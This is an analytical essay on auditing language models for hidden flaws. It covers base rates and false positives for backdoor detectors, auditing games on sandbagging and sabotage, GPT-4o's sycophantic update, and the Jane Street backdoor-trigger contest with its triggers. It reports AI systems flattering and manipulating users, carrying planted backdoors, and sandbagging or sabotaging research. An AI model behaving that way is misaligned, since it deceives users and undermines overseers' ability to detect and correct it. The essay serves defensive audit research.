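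Results can vary just as widely when the information stays the same. Sheshadri and colleagues told every agent that there was a flaw, but success ranged from 22.3% with the honesty-steering tool to 58.0% with the best one. Success also depended on how they had trained the target. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Cox and colleagues' single sentence increased the share of hard targets that students found by about 12 percentage points. Differences between tools and targets as large as these could easily hide an effect of that size.

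The rate of false accusations also varies. In the practice round of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged none of the three clean models, but in the first phase of the final game they flagged all three. The task was the same both times, and nobody told them which models were clean. The change was not due to the auditors being told that a flaw existed.

Studies with human auditors are also limited because a team can't replay a game once it knows the answers. Taylor and colleagues had one team in the final game. The 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite had four, three of which found a planted objective. Neither game had enough teams to separate the effect of what auditors knew from differences in skill. An AI agent can repeat an audit many times without remembering it, so researchers could change one sentence in its instructions and keep everything else the same.

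None of these studies did so, and no AI audit with either human or AI auditors appears to have published such a comparison. A small test of two prompts could sit unnoticed in the appendix of a paper about something else. On the available evidence, though, nobody has isolated the effect of knowing that a flaw exists in an AI audit. Comparisons between the existing studies are confounded, because the auditors' information changed together with the tools, the targets, the time limits and the scoring:

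| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Prasanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 | A team of human researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading prepared answers |
| What the auditor heard | One flaw is certainly present | Any of the five models could be sandbagging | There is one flaw or none, but be decisive |
| Who ended the search | The organisers, after 25,000 tokens | The organisers, after 160 and then 80 person-hours | The researchers, who supplied 1 to 50 answers |
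| Cost of a wrong guess | None, with up to ten guesses | One false accusation lost the game | None |
| Clean models | None | Three of five | Two, tested separately |
| Result on flawed models | Found the flaw in 35.5% of runs with chat, 58.0% with the best tool and 22.3% with honesty steering | Caught one of two in each phase | Exact description in 62% of readings of the original models, at best |
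| Result on clean models | Not measured | Flagged three of three, then two of three | Reported a flaw in 47% to 92% of readings |

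## What is a reported flaw worth where most models are clean?

Three numbers determine how likely a report that a model has a flaw is to be right. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of flawed models that the auditor reports, and the *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of clean models that the auditor reports. The third number is the base rate, used here as the prior, π.

Of all the models an auditor examines, a share π*d* are flawed and reported, and a share (1−π)*f* are clean and reported. The share of reports that are real is therefore

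π*d* / [π*d* + (1−π)*f*]

This is Bayes' theorem again, with each report counting as evidence with a likelihood ratio of *d*/*f*.

Egler and colleagues built an agent to rate fine-tuning jobs, and its results provide figures for *d* and *f*. Its fullest set of tools let it read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, adapt a standard test of harmful answers to the attack it suspected, and run code. With these tools, it caught 56.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 jobs at those rates.

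| Base rate | Attacks reported | Harmless jobs reported | Reports that are real | Unreported jobs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,810 | 50 | 98% | 31% |
| 10% | 562 | 90 | 86% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 5% | 0.04% |

Nearly all the jobs are harmless in both of the last two rows, so the number of false reports hardly differs between them, but the number of real reports falls to a tenth. Half of the agent's reports would be real at a base rate of about 1.7%.

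A report can be useful even if it is probably wrong. At a base rate of 1%, a company that looked into all 155 reported jobs would find 56 attacks, while 155 jobs picked at random would include one or two. A 36% chance of an attack is high enough to justify examining a job more closely, but too low to justify banning the customer.

Clean verdicts become more reliable as flaws become rarer, mostly because there are fewer flaws to miss. At a base rate of 1%, a job that the agent passes has a 0.4% chance of being an attack, down from only 1% before the agent looked at it.

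### The same argument about computer break-ins

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Its hypothetical example is a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records.

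Even if the software catches every break-in, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, just 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such software more than missed break-ins do, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of break-ins they expect to detect.

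Based on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. By that standard, a company that used Egler and colleagues' agent would start to ignore it if fewer than about 1.7% of jobs were attacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the software useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

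A model auditor may be in a better position than Axelsson's operator, who faces new alarms every day. A team that audits a few dozen models a year can spend days checking each report.

### One false alarm in a hundred audits

The 1% false-positive rate in the table comes from a single false alarm. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of harmless jobs with each set of tools, and one audit with the fullest set reached the threshold of 9 out of 10. If the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. At a base rate of 1%, the share of reports that are real could then be anywhere from 9% to 96%. The uncertainty is even greater because the 100 audits covered only five harmless jobs.

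Avoiding that one false alarm would have required a stricter threshold, which would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Allowing a 5% false-positive rate would have raised detection only to 60.1%. At a base rate of 1%, it would also have reduced the share of reports that were real from 36% to 11%.

Egler and colleagues chose difficult cases. They fine-tuned all 13 models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They took the attacks from earlier research, picking ones that get past a filter that checks training examples one at a time. For example, two attacks taught a model to answer harmful requests in secret code, and another hid a small amount of attack data in an ordinary dataset. The harmless fine-tuning jobs used two general collections of questions and answers, data on proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

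The agent often gave the harmless jobs high risk scores, sometimes with good reason. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The teaching examples could help someone exploit insecure code. The agent also rated the protein job risky because it thought the data contained false medical information.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, one of the general collections, had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards. The agent used a simple letter-substitution code to ask for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tuned model supplied a list. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. Better tools may therefore produce more false positives as well as more detections.

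Some false alarms seem to come from randomness in a single audit, so repeating the audit can help. In tests by Egler and colleagues, a single agent using only the training data and questions to the models caught 5.6% of attacks with no false positives allowed. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, it caught 49.4%. But repetition can't correct a mistake that every audit makes, such as treating an accidental weakness as an attack.

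### Testing detectors on clean models

Researchers often test detectors mainly on flawed models. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, point out that most of their results assume the model has a backdoor, whereas a real auditor wouldn't know whether it does. So they also ran their detector on 48 clean image classifiers, and it raised 12 false alarms.

The detector fits a small add-on to the classifier for each class of image and measures how much the add-on has to change the model. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so the add-on for that class should have to change the model less. Two versions of this test each flag suspicious classes, and the detector raises an alarm when both flag the same class. In a clean model, such overlaps happen by chance more often when there are few classes. The false-positive rate was 41.7% for classifiers with ten classes and 8.3% for those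 with many more.

On backdoored models, the detector ranked the correct target class first 86.7% of the time. This figure measures how well it identifies the target when a backdoor is present, not how often it detects a backdoor. Even if it raised an alarm on every backdoored model, with false alarms on a quarter of clean ones, 31% of its alarms would be real if 10% of models had backdoors, and 4% if 1% did.

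But false alarms from this detector do little damage. When it flags a model, it tries to remove the suspected backdoor, which reduced accuracy in the 12 clean models by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most. A user might accept that loss for many clean models, but a company could hardly accuse innocent customers that often.

Other detectors have raised no false alarms, but they were tested on very few clean models. *Patronus (2025)* reports none on 15 clean language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)*, a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would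 need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A false-positive rate can also look low because it is measured per test instead of per model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection (2026)* evaluates a method that feeds a language model's output back to it as input. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of runs on backdoored models and falsely reported one in 0.17% of runs on clean models. If runs were independent, an auditor who made 200 of them on a clean model would have a 29% chance of at least one false trigger. A single suspicious result is weaker evidence the more tests an auditor has run, so auditors should take account of that number.

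### When auditors expect few flaws

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told auditors to assume a 50% chance of sabotage. The researchers calculate that only about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be real if the prevalence of sabotage were 1%, but they caution that a different prior could change how auditors behave.

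Auditors who believe that flaws are rare may stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence. Both changes should lower the detection rate and may also lower the false-positive rate. The share of reports that are real depends on the ratio between the two rates. If both fell by half, a report would be worth as much as before, but auditors would miss more flaws. A report becomes more valuable only if the false-positive rate falls by a larger proportion than the detection rate.

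Cox and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how large these changes might be. Students who thought a display might have no target found 15% fewer of the single hard targets than students who were sure it contained one, and they clicked on a distractor in 46% fewer of those displays. If the rates in the fine-tuning study fell in the same proportions, detection would be 47.8% and the false-positive rate 0.54%. The table shows the row for a base rate of 1%, again for 10,000 jobs, recalculated with both rates lowered and with only detection lowered.

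| Assumption | Attacks reported | Harmless jobs reported | Reports that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 56 | 99 | 36% | 44 |
| Both rates fall, as among the students | 48 | 53 | 47% | 52 |
| Only detection falls | 48 | 99 | 33% | 52 |

This is only an illustration, because every display in the experiment had a target, so the clicks were not false alarms on empty displays. Judging by the radiology studies, the last row may be closer to what would happen with human auditors.

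An AI agent might not adjust to how rare flaws are. Egler and colleagues' agent starts each audit afresh, with no information about how common attacks are or how many harmless jobs it has already passed. Its behaviour should change only if somebody changes its instructions or the model that runs it.

The rates can change when the models differ, even if the auditor behaves the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean models fine-tuned from the same original. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe from the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, it flagged none.

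Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a large US military test of intrusion detectors. The detectors caught far fewer new attacks than familiar ones, but they did not raise more false alarms. Axelsson attributed this to the organisers varying the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Auditing games could have the same weakness if their clean models are all alike. Released models come from many developers with different data and methods, so they probably contain harmless oddities that no test set includes.

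### How many released models have a flaw?

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of how many released models contain a learned backdoor or another hidden harmful behaviour. The 50% rate in many test sets is a design choice. For example, Reese and colleagues describe a set of language models of which about half had backdoors, but we can't infer from this how common backdoors are in the models that people download.

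The best available counts are of malicious software inside model files, which is a different danger. *Models Are Codes (2024)* describes a scan of more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, that found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks (2024)* counts a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations such as running commands on the user's computer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do (2026)* reports four real malware samples.

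A model file can contain malicious software without the model having a learned flaw such as a backdoor, and vice versa. The figure of one in 7,700 therefore isn't an estimate of how common learned flaws are. If they were that rare, fewer than 1% of the flaws reported by an auditor with the rates in the first table would be real.

Researchers could estimate the base rate by auditing a random sample of released models, but they would have to correct for the auditor's errors. If the auditor reports a share *q* of the sample, the estimate is

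π = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If audits reported flaws in 2% of the sampled models, the rates from the fine-tuning study would imply that about 1.8% of models are flawed. But if the true false-positive rate were 2%, the same result would be consistent with no flaws. When flaws are rare, researchers can't estimate how common they are unless they know the false-positive rate very precisely.

### What counts as a flaw, and as a separate model

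The base rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Deliberately planted triggers may be very rare, while accidental weakening of safeguards may be common in fine-tuned models. Three of the five harmless jobs in the fine-tuning study produced models that could count as flawed under a broad enough definition: the Kashmiri model, the Alpaca model and the one trained on insecure teaching code.

The definition of a flaw also changes the detection and false-positive rates. An auditor who reports the Alpaca model is wrong if the question is whether a customer attacked the company, but right if the question is whether fine-tuning made the model less safe. A base rate that includes accidental weaknesses therefore should not be combined with a false-positive rate that treats them as harmless. A report is easier to judge if it states what kind of flaw the auditor claims to have found.

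Some flaws also pass from a model to the modified versions that developers publish. *Patronus* deals with backdoors of this kind. In a collection of 1,000 models descended from 20 originals, one original might have a backdoor that survives in all 400 of its derivatives, while the other models are clean. The base rate is then 5% of originals but about 40% of individual models. The prior for a model picked at random should be about 40%, while 5% is the rate at which developers release backdoored originals. Axelsson raised a related problem about intrusion detection, where the rates depend on how many log records count as one event.

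Related models are not independent evidence. A harmless quirk in one original model could trigger false alarms in hundreds of its derivatives, so a false-positive rate measured on that family may be far from the rate for other models. But once auditors have confirmed a backdoor in one model, they should strongly suspect its relatives, even if backdoors are rare overall.

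## Why are odd behaviours in released models seldom traced to their cause?

To trace an odd behaviour to its cause, somebody first has to notice it, reproduce it and report it. Investigators then have to rule out harmless explanations and look for the root cause. People can give up at any of these five stages, and the losses multiply. If people carried on 80% of the time at each stage, they would trace about a third of odd behaviours to a cause, but if they carried on half the time, they would trace only 3%. So if knowing that a model has a flaw makes an auditor even somewhat more persistent at each stage, the auditor is much more likely to find the cause.

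### Noticing that something is off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

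OpenAI had to weigh this impression against mostly good measurements. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead and finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early use showed that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

The testers' concern went no further because nobody had found a way to measure it, while the case for release was backed by metrics. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. But the decision was easy to defend at the time, because a new version of a model often feels a little different and usually nothing is wrong.

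An auditor who knew that the update had a flaw would have read the same evidence differently. They would have concluded from the good test results that the tests didn't cover the flaw, and treated the testers' unease as the best lead. The obvious next step would have been to ask the testers for examples and build a test from those. People outside the company have no colleagues paid to try models out, and their vague impressions are even less likely to be taken seriously.

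### Making it happen again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an odd answer may not come back when someone repeats the prompt. If a model gives an odd answer 1% of the time, ten repeats will fail to reproduce it about nine times out of ten, and it takes about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Someone who presumes the model has no flaws will probably attribute the answer to chance after ten failed repeats. An auditor who knows the model has a flaw has a reason to run all 300, and to check whether the answer depended on something earlier in the conversation.

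A case from ordinary software shows how much can depend on this stage. In 2024 Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a set of data-compression tools for Linux. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he describes noticing over several weeks that remote logins used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A test login that the server refused took 0.807 seconds with the new version of xz installed, up from 0.299.

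When Freund started the login server by hand, the delay at first disappeared. The backdoor stayed inactive unless several conditions held, one of which was the absence of a setting that terminals normally provide. Many people would have concluded from the fast manual run that the delay was a quirk of their system. Freund worked out the conditions, which let him produce the delay at will. He then compared what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, and found that the two runs diverged inside the compression library.

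He probably kept going because both symptoms involved the same library, a single command could measure the delay, and he could compare the new version with the old one. No one had announced that a backdoor existed, but he suspected tampering before he knew the full answer, at first in the package distributed by Debian, a version of Linux. He writes that he is not a security researcher, so he was not a specialist who expected attacks everywhere.

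People investigating an oddity in a language model rarely have such a clean comparison. Even when they can compare a fine-tuned model with the original, many answers will differ, and most of those differences are intended.

### Telling somebody who can help

When Freund published his findings, he did not yet know exactly what the hidden code checked before letting an intruder in. Another programmer, Florian Weimer, had helped by extracting the code. Freund had sent an early report to Debian's security team, and later told a mailing list that serves several Linux distributions. He did not report the problem to the xz project, because whoever had added the code seemed to be working from inside it. That person had also changed the next version to work around the errors from the memory-checking tool, which might have removed one of the clues.

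A person who finds an oddity in an open-weight model may not know whether to tell the original developer, someone who published a modified copy or whoever runs the model, since any of them could have caused it. A useful report also has to state the exact version, the full prompt and the settings, which an ordinary user may not have recorded. Without these details, the recipient may try the prompt once, get a normal answer and close the report.

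Auditors on a team that knows a flaw exists can share weak leads early, because their colleagues are looking for the same thing. An outsider has to persuade someone who has no reason to suspect a flaw and who may also be responsible for it, as with xz.

### Harmless explanations

Most odd behaviours have dull causes. Investigators can check for four common ones:

| Possible cause | How it can resemble a flaw | Check |
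|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A rare answer appears by chance | Repeat the prompt many times, on this model and on the one it came from |
| Prompt format | The model receives text in a layout it was not trained on | Use the developer's format, then vary small details |
| Compression | Rounding the weights to save memory changes some answers | Run the model with its original weights |
| Faulty serving software | The program that runs the model cuts off, alters or delays text | Run the same weights with different software |

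An auditor who knows that a model has a flaw still needs these checks, because a flawed model also gives some answers by chance and reacts badly to strange formats. When an oddity turns out to be harmless, an auditor who presumes the model is clean can stop there, but one who is certain of a flaw has ruled out only one candidate.

Harmless causes can also explain part of an anomaly, which makes it tempting to stop too early. This happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model. Researchers often improve such models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that the model improved even when they assigned rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct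 answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and examined the prompt format. The untrained model did much worse when the questions were in Qwen's official chat format, so its starting score was probably too low, and some of the improvement may have come from the model getting used to the format. But format alone could not fully explain the results, because random rewards did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from another model family, and eventually made it worse.

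### From the anomaly to its cause

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues for *contamination*, meaning that the model saw test questions during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. On this account, random rewards made Qwen more likely to produce answers it already remembered, without teaching it any mathematics.

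*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the models by comparing each original with a copy trained on misleading rewards. It found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo, another open model.

Other researchers blame the training method. To keep training stable, it limits, or *clips*, how far each step can change the model. This limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as working through problems in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model's choices are spread. It also says that its training problems probably do not overlap with Qwen's training data. That is relevant to its experiment, but it doesn't show whether Qwen had seen the questions in MATH-500.

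A third explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. Its supporters calculate that clipping has too small an effect to act as a signal, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence for contamination is strong, but several teams have worked on the problem for more than a year without agreeing on a cause.

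Few anomalies get this much attention. This one was large and easy to reproduce, and anyone could download the model. It also cast doubt on other people's results, because if random rewards can raise a model's score, a higher score doesn't show that a new training method works. Researchers who studied the puzzle could protect their own work and publish a paper, whereas a user who gets one strange answer from a chatbot has neither reason to keep investigating.

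Access to the training history helps, but it doesn't guarantee a clear answer. OpenAI had full records of its changes to GPT-4o, yet its early assessment was only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Somebody with only the weights could have shown that the model was sycophantic but could hardly have traced the sycophancy to these changes.

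Auditors in an auditing game can skip much of this last stage. They know that someone trained the flaw into the model, and the agent in *AuditBench* only has to name the behaviour, not explain how the training produced it. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that the same auditors could trace a naturally occurring anomaly to its cause.

### Who pays for the investigation

The person who investigates an anomaly spends time and computing on it, while everyone who uses the model benefits from the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigation takes 40 hours, that 1% of such anomalies have a serious cause, and that finding a serious cause would save each of 1,000 users ten hours. The expected benefit is 100 hours across all users, which makes the investigation worthwhile for the group, but only six minutes for an investigator who is one of them.

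Even if knowing that the model has a flaw raised the chance of a serious cause from 1% to 30%, the investigator's own expected benefit would be only three hours, still far less than the time the search would take. Economists would call this a public goods problem. Stopping a search when the expected benefit no longer justifies the time is right for the group only if the searcher counts the benefits to everyone, and an unpaid searcher may not.

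Switching to another model is also easier for a user than finding the cause. OpenAI did something similar when it brought back the earlier GPT-4o, which solved the immediate problem before anyone had fully explained it. OpenAI kept investigating because it planned to release more updates and needed to avoid the same mistake, but a user who has switched models has no such reason to continue.

Dismissing odd behaviours also usually looks like good judgement. If 1% of them have a serious cause, someone who calls them all harmless will be right 99% of the time but will miss every serious flaw. The lack of feedback described earlier makes this habit hard to correct.

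Compared with people who examine released models, auditors who know that a flaw exists often have different incentives as well as different information. Their employer pays for their time, their job is to find the flaw, and an answer key will show whether they were right. If they are more persistent, these conditions may explain some of the difference.

### Contests with an announced backdoor

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest that offered both kinds of encouragement. It released three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and announced that each contained a backdoor. Entrants had to find the trigger. They could download the weights or send prompts through an online service that also let them see activity inside the models. The contest also included a much smaller warm-up model with its own backdoor.

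Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reports the results for about 100 entrants, including himself:

| Model | What set off the backdoor | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, which made the model work out the next grid | 3 |
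| Models 2 and 3 | Undisclosed when Jane Street announced the winners in May | None |

Announcing a backdoor was not enough for most people to find it, but some searched hard after the announcement. Kruger worked on the puzzle for six weeks around a full-time job, sent more than 5,000 test prompts and rented powerful computers by the hour. For *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two friends also rented computers and wrote software to search for triggers in the full-size models. Few people would do this much work just because a released model had given a few strange answers.

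*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an entrant who solved model 1, describes how knowing that backdoors existed affected the search. When the entrant typed "banana", model 3 repeated the word over and over. In normal use this would be a curiosity, but the entrant recalls that "your senses were tuned to the limit". The models' claims to be Claude or ChatGPT and their sudden replies in German also led to long explorations. Some of these oddities also occur in the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

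The entrant spent about a month studying prompts and internal activity, then on the last day compared the altered weights with the originals. In model 1, the comparison highlighted fragments of text made of the letter O and full stops, which Google's Gemini model identified as a possible Game of Life pattern. Given a small grid, model 1 calculated the next step, while model 2 only guessed that the grid was a picture. The entrant kept searching through a month of failure because they were certain the backdoor existed, but they made the breakthrough by changing method.

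Knowing that a flaw existed did not keep the search going indefinitely. When the contest ended, the entrant still had ideas about models 2 and 3 but expected testing them to take a lot of time and money. The work had already cost a few hundred euros, according to the version of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* on the entrant's own site.

### Convincing evidence for the wrong answer

Kruger submitted answers for all three large models and was wrong about every one. He claimed that the phrase "Current date: October 2025" activated model 1. The model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times unless the prompt included that phrase. Other months didn't work, and neither did October in other years. Another entrant congratulated him on a complete solution. Kruger later concluded that the models had only been following suggestions in the prompt, as chatbots often do.

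His comparison of the weights had also turned up the real clue, many full stops and Os, but he discarded them as noise and kept "October", which fitted his idea of a date-based trigger. That idea came partly from reading about the contest's creators and their interest in an earlier paper on backdoors. Someone who thought the model might be clean could have made the same mistake, but might have been less willing to accept the best available candidate as the answer.

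*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an equally puzzling result. The entrant asked model 1 to write code that checks a user's login details. With no extra instruction, the code scrambled the passwords before comparing them. When "Current year: 2025." was added to the system instructions, the code compared them as plain text, which is less secure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. The effect disappeared when the entrant removed the colon or moved the sentence to the user's message. "Hello." also triggered it, but "bananas" did not.

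The entrant had been careful to repeat each result and test similar prompts. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, an earlier write-up by the same entrant, argued that model 1 appeared to have a family of backdoor-like triggers based on dates. After Jane Street revealed the answer, the entrant described the changes as possible false positives. They may just reflect how sensitive language models are to small changes in a prompt. But a model that writes less secure code after a greeting could matter more to users than one that plays the Game of Life, and the contest gave nobody a reason to explain that behaviour.

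Serving problems also made the cause harder to trace. Many of the same entrant's requests to model 3 stalled without producing any text. The backdoor or an overloaded service might have caused the stalls, and the entrant did not determine which.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* describes a general difficulty: the researchers could produce plenty of strange output, but had no principled way to tell whether it came from a backdoor, an ordinary quirk or a side effect of their own methods. In two sensible controls, their search software could not find a reliable trigger for the same output in the original DeepSeek-V3, or make one altered model produce the output they had linked to another. Their answer for model 1 was still wrong. Such controls can show that a behaviour is specific to one model, but not that it is a backdoor, because fine-tuning can have side effects that are just as specific.

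Contest results can't be compared directly with open-ended scrutiny, because contests also offer prizes, deadlines, publicity and other people to talk to. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, from an organisation called Vulcora, offers seven small models, of which one openly demonstrates how the backdoor works, five are decoys and one has a secret trigger. Entrants therefore know that exactly one of the other six models contains what they are looking for. Someone who works on it for weeks may be responding to this information, the prize money or both.

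### How seldom is seldom?

The claim that people seldom trace odd behaviours to their cause rests mainly on the argument about incentives, not on a measured rate. We can't estimate one from the Qwen, GPT-4o and xz cases, which became well known because somebody pursued them or the consequences were too obvious to ignore, whereas people who shrug at a strange answer and try again leave no record.

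Researchers could start with the websites where developers share models, taking a random sample of reports of odd behaviour and recording how many ended with a confirmed cause. The result would be hard to interpret because it would leave out behaviour that users never reported and count some user mistakes as unexplained behaviour. Researchers would also have to investigate some of the unexplained reports thoroughly to estimate how many had a serious cause.

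Contest write-ups are unusual because they preserve some of the anomalies that entrants gave up on. These include the plain-text passwords in model 1, a response from model 2 that changed format when a request for a poem mentioned spring but not autumn, and endless repetition in model 3. Some of these could still turn out to be connected to the two undisclosed backdoors. Most remain unexplained, even though the entrants knew that something was hidden in each model and recorded the behaviours in detail.

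## How can audits be designed so that persistence does not depend on being told?

An auditing game should show how auditors would perform in a real audit, so its rules should resemble those of a real audit even if that makes the auditors less successful. People reviewing a released model are trying to find flaws, so they can use any method that keeps them searching and has acceptable drawbacks. For example, falsely announcing that every released model has a flaw might make reviewers more persistent, but a game with the same announcement couldn't show how auditors search without it.

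### Making tests more like real audits

Auditing games need clean models, because organisers can't measure false positives without them. Auditors who see only flawed models may also report flaws too readily. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes a study in which people raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

Auditors also shouldn't be able to guess the share of flawed models. If half of the models in every round have a flaw, experienced auditors will expect half even when nobody tells them. Organisers could choose a new share at random for each round and tell the auditors so. In some rounds they could also state the share, to find out whether auditors adjust to it.

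Organisers can measure persistence directly if auditors decide when to stop and may answer "no flaw". Working longer must then mean giving something up, since auditors will probably use all the available hours otherwise. Organisers could give each auditor ten models and 100 hours to divide among them, so that each hour spent on one model leaves less time for the others, as it does for a reviewer with a queue of released models.

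A supposedly clean model may also contain a real flaw that nobody planted. To avoid counting its discovery as a false positive, organisers could ask auditors for a verdict only on planted behaviours and collect other findings separately.

### A score that makes false accusations costly

Organisers can ask auditors for the probability that a model has a flaw and grade the answer with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a clean one, so lower scores are better. An auditor who gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a flaw scores 0.81, while one who gives it 20% scores 0.04.

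| What the auditor states | Average penalty if every model is flawed | Average penalty if half are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for every model | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% for every model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for flawed models, 20% for clean ones | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In a game with only flawed models, an auditor who always claims to be certain that the model is flawed gets a perfect score. When half of the models are clean, the same auditor does worse than one who always says 50% without examining anything.

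The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an auditor believes that the probability of a flaw is *q* but states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1−*p*)² + (1−*q*)*p*² = *q*(1−*q*) + (*p*−*q*)²

Under the Brier score, an auditor's expected penalty is smallest when they state the probability they believe. In the sandbagging game, a clean verdict required a stated probability of 50% or less, so an auditor who believed 60% could have had a reason to state 49%. Under the Brier score, stating 49% would increase that auditor's expected penalty by about 0.012 and gain them nothing.

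Auditors could still submit ten guesses, as in *AuditBench*, if they attached a probability to each. The penalty for a wrong guess would be 0.0025 at 5% and 0.81 at 90%. Leaving out the correct behaviour would count as giving it 0%, for a penalty of 1. Auditors would therefore have a reason to list weak candidates, but not to present them as strong ones.

However, the score gives auditors less reason to persist when flaws are rare. If half of the models have a flaw, a search that finds 82% of the flaws present and never raises a false alarm reduces the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.08. If only 10% have one, the same search reduces the penalty from 0.09 to 0.02. Organisers who want to encourage long searches for rare flaws could add a bonus for each confirmed flaw.

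### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure how knowing about a flaw changes an audit, researchers could prepare equal numbers of flawed and clean models. They would tell some auditors that their model certainly has a flaw, tell others that there is a 50% chance of one, and tell the rest nothing about whether it has one. Each message would be used with both kinds of model, making six conditions. The researchers would assign auditors to these conditions at random, whereas Cox and colleagues tested one group of students after the other. The tools, scoring and other instructions would be the same in every condition.

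The main outcomes would be how long auditors search before they stop, how often they identify the planted flaw, and how often they report a flaw in a clean model. Auditors should have a generous time limit and get no reminders to keep looking. Researchers should report how many reach the limit, since those auditors might have continued much longer.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured a 35.5% success rate for an AI agent using ordinary chat. Suppose that certainty raised this rate by 12 percentage points, as much as it raised the success rate of Cox and colleagues' students. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, researchers would need about 260 runs on flawed models for each message, or 780 for all three, which is fewer than Sheshadri and colleagues made for each set of tools. They would also need another 780 runs on clean models, and they should spread the runs over many models,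 because repeated audits of one model are not independent.

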